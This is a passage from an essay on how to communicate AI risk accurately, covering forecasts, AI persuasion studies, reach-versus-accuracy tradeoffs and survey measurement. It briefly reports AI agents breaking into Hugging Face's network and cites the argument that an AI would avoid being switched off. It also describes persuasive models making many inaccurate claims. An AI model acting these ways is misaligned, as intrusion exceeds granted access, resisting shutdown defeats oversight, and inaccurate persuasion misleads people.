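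A dismissive message can rest on a single case too. In 2024 people shared screenshots of chatbots saying that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. Chatbots did make this mistake, probably because they process text in chunks of several letters rather than one letter at a time. But it was poor evidence about what they could do on other tasks, so it did not show that AI was too stupid to be dangerous.

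Certainty gets attention as well. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition in the book's thesis, which is about a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. Experts dispute even this narrower claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks fears of a takeover are overblown, said in a 2022 podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun may still be right that they don't understand the physical world as people do, but he had said "never" about something easy to check.

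Confidence makes speakers more believable until they make a visible mistake. In a 2007 study, Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues had people judge witnesses in an invented trial. Confident witnesses were more believable at first, but once witnesses turned out to be wrong about a detail, people trusted one who had admitted being unsure of it more than one who had been confident about everything.

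Campaigners are least likely to face this penalty when they exaggerate the most important claims about superintelligence. A speaker who is wrong about what today's systems can do may be found out within months, but one who is too certain that superintelligence will kill everyone, or that it can't, won't be found out until somebody builds it.

### Predictions with dates

A date makes a prediction more newsworthy, but it also lets people know when they can check it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has said that he spoke too broadly. People who doubt his later warnings about superintelligence still bring up this prediction, even though it was only about radiology.

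The scenario "AI 2027" has a year in its title, although several of its authors expected superintelligence to take longer. The text gives the more careful forecast, but far more people will remember the title. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will conclude that the warning about the danger was wrong, when only the schedule of one possible path was wrong.

Forecasts of slow progress fail too. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. These failures probably damage a forecaster's reputation less, because people are more likely to notice when something they were promised doesn't happen than when something happens early.

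Climate campaigners have more experience with failed predictions. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970, and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. They worried that these failures would make the public less willing to trust climate scientists. The worry is plausible, but their study did not measure trust.

Some loss of trust would be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or careless. When a careful forecaster gives something a 90% chance, it fails to happen 10% of the time. When a careless one does so, it fails 60% of the time. After one failure, the odds that this forecaster is careful are:

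odds = 0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.60) = 1 to 6

The listener should now put the chance that the forecaster is careful at about 14%. But the listener has learned almost nothing about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because that doesn't depend on one person's forecasting. It would be a mistake to trust everyone who shares the forecaster's concern less by the same amount.

A speaker can avoid most of this by giving a probability and a condition. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2030 has told listeners that it probably won't arrive by then. The condition matters because a warning that leads people to prevent harm can later look false. Programmers repaired many computer systems before 2000, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

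### Simple pictures that are wrong

People often dismiss a chatbot by saying it "just predicts the next word". This describes the first stage of training quite well, but companies then train the system further, for example by rewarding it for solving problems, and connect it to tools that let it act on other computers. A listener who knows only the short explanation may infer that such a system could never break into a company's network, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July 2026.

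Speakers who are alarmed about superintelligence shorten Bostrom's argument that an AI would avoid being switched off to the claim that it "wants to live". This makes the AI sound like a frightened animal, but the argument doesn't depend on the AI having feelings.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments that small changes in how AI is described can affect what people believe about it (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*). In the first, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos under five minutes long, or no video. The videos presented the language models behind chatbots as machines, as tools or as companions, and otherwise gave the same information. Participants then rated how much these models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions,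 remembering things and feeling tired.

People who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos didn't change those ratings. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later in a second experiment with 604 people, where the machine video also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Explaining how a system works may therefore help people use it more sensibly, even if it doesn't change what they think the system is. The videos did not mention superintelligence. Few researchers think a chatbot gets tired, but some of the 40 ratings have no agreed right answer.

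### What persuades and what is true

The largest study of AI persuasion gives some idea of how far persuasiveness and accuracy can diverge. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In each conversation, one of 19 AI models tried to persuade a participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

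The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when a model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than one point. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion.

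An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 of these claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the share of accurate claims was lower when the models were instructed to use facts. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

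The table shows what happened when the researchers compared different ways of training or instructing the models.

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Selecting the replies predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
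| Telling a model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims do not persuade better than true ones. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that took part in the research, offers another explanation. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of facts it can state reliably and start adding weaker claims.

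The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They also made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that they made seven times as many inaccurate claims per conversation (6 or 7, compared with about one) and three times as many accurate ones (15 or 16, compared with about five).

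*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, an AI or a human tried by text to change a listener's view on one of ten British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each debater had been paid to research the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

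| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

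Listeners were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A campaign therefore can't rely on its audience to reject its mistakes, or treat people's reports that they learned a lot as evidence that they did.

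When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Neither study was about superintelligence or tested what listeners knew afterwards, so it is unknown how many of the false claims they came to believe. Participants were also paid, so the studies don't show whether the conversations would hold the attention of people who weren't. Outside a study, most people would probably leave a conversation that made 37 claims about tax policy. Persuasion doesn't always reduce accuracy, since some of the AI models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A campaign that uses AI could have people check its claims before sending them.

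Pursuing goals other than attention can also reduce accuracy. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that when researchers there trained chatbots to sound warmer, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims.

### Reach against accuracy

A campaigner might accept leaving some people with false beliefs in order to reach more people. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on numbers that campaigns rarely collect. In an invented example, message A is dramatic and reaches 1,000,000 people, while message B is careful and reaches 200,000.

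| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Gain a true belief | 5% = 50,000 | 8% = 16,000 |
| Gain a false belief | 4% = 40,000 | 0.5% = 1,000 |

A produces 34,000 more true beliefs than B and 39,000 more false ones. Let w be the harm of one false belief as a share of the benefit of one true belief. Then A is better only if:

34,000 > w × 39,000

which means that w has to be below about 0.87. If a false belief does exactly as much harm as a true belief does good, A is worth 10,000 true beliefs and B is worth 15,000, even though B reaches a fifth as many people. If a false belief does half as much harm, A wins by 30,000 to 15,500.

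The right value of w depends on the belief. It would be low if people wrongly thought the attack on Hugging Face happened in June, but high if they thought scientists had already solved the control problem or that extinction was certain, because either belief might stop them from supporting a useful law. There are also reasons to set w higher than the belief alone would justify. A correction seldom removes a false belief completely, and people who find out that a campaign misled them may ignore its next message.

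Campaigners also have choices other than A and B. With w at one half, B would match A if it reached about 387,000 people, so spending more on advertising B might be better than switching to A. Correcting the one misleading sentence in A might be cheaper still.

### How plainly to speak about extinction

Campaigners who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that claim. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation headed by Nate Soares, thinks they should. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay on MIRI's website, Soares argues that listeners will treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

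A reader commenting on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* added that a plain statement leaves people free to disagree, while a phrase such as "we can all agree" pressures them to go along. MIRI also has a practical reason to be candid. It wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and few people would accept such a drastic measure just to protect office jobs.

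Soares's argument about confidence would work just as well for a false claim. If listeners copy the speaker's certainty, they may become surer without having better reasons. At the Harvard event where Soares spoke, newcomers' confidence rose most, and nobody tested what they had learned. Speakers should therefore be candid about their doubts too. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% should say so without embarrassment.

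Trippenbach and colleagues would start with messages about jobs and children, which did best in their test. They argue that people who want action on familiar harms will create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks. They acknowledge that people who already work on AI safety were moved by warnings of mortal danger, but think such people are unusual. Their best argument is that a true message about extinction does no good if nearly everyone ignores it.

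One objection is that the resulting laws may not help. Parliament could ban chatbots from posing as teenagers' friends and require companies to pay for retraining without doing anything about superintelligence. Voters might then think the government had dealt with AI.

Another objection is that the strategy is dishonest because campaigners talk about something other than their main worry. But they can honestly choose which true thing to say first, as long as the proposed law would do what their message implies. An environmental group that wants to cut emissions can tell homeowners that insulation will lower their heating bills, because it will. Similarly, a law that slowed AI development in general might well protect some jobs, so a campaign could honestly talk about jobs when promoting it. But if a law only required companies to test whether their models escape human control, it would protect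 hardly any jobs, and advertising it as a jobs law would mislead people even if every sentence about jobs were true.

Campaigners should also be open about their larger aim. Trippenbach and colleagues explained their strategy in a public paper, but people who see an advertisement about jobs won't have read it. A line in the advertisement saying that the group also works to prevent a catastrophe would be enough. If that line would put off many supporters, those people were backing an aim they had not agreed to. The same standard applies to the industry's super PAC, whose advertisements often don't mention AI.

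Others fear that any publicity for superintelligence encourages people to build it, and there is some evidence for this. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned about superintelligence for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. An older precedent is the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which the United States went on to build itself.

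It suits Altman to give a critic part of the credit for his own company, so he isn't a neutral source. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI and might have found the money elsewhere. More importantly, the argument was stronger in 2010 than it is now. Several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so a newspaper article is unlikely to give anyone the idea, and silence would mostly keep voters from learning about these efforts.

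The worry is still partly justified for governments. A defence ministry that hears that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world could decide to join the race. A speaker who wants to discourage racing would do better to stress that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, since a country gains nothing by winning if it loses control of what it built. This message is also closer to what the evidence supports.

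### What to measure besides concern

Most campaigns measure whether a message made people more worried or more willing to support a law, which doesn't show whether it made them better informed. A campaign could find out by adding a few factual questions to the same survey, if it randomly assigns some people to see no message.

Factual knowledge is the easiest to measure. The survey can ask whether superintelligence exists yet, whether any company says it is trying to build it, and what happened at Hugging Face. It should also ask people to describe in their own words what the message said, because their answers can reveal misunderstandings the campaign didn't anticipate. For example, viewers of an advertisement about Hugging Face might wrongly conclude that the agents were superintelligent.

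To measure discernment, the survey can add a mixed list of true and false claims, some alarming and some reassuring.

Confidence should match the evidence. For questions with known answers, researchers can ask people how sure they are of each answer and calculate:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

Suppose that before a talk, people are 65% sure of their answers on average and get 60% right. Afterwards, they are 85% sure and get 65% right. They have learned something, but their overconfidence has risen from 5 percentage points to 20. The talk would look like a success in a survey that measured only knowledge.

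This calculation doesn't work for claims that are still unsettled, but the survey can ask whether the question is settled. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence and someone who thinks the idea is silly can both correctly answer that scientists have not established whether it would resist being switched off. If a message makes fewer people give that answer, it has misled people, whether it convinced them that superintelligence would resist or that it wouldn't.

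Campaigners will be tempted to excuse a popular message that fails these tests, so they should set a limit before they see the results. For example, they might drop any message that creates more than one false belief for every ten true ones. In the invented comparison, B would pass with one in sixteen, and A would fail with eight in ten.
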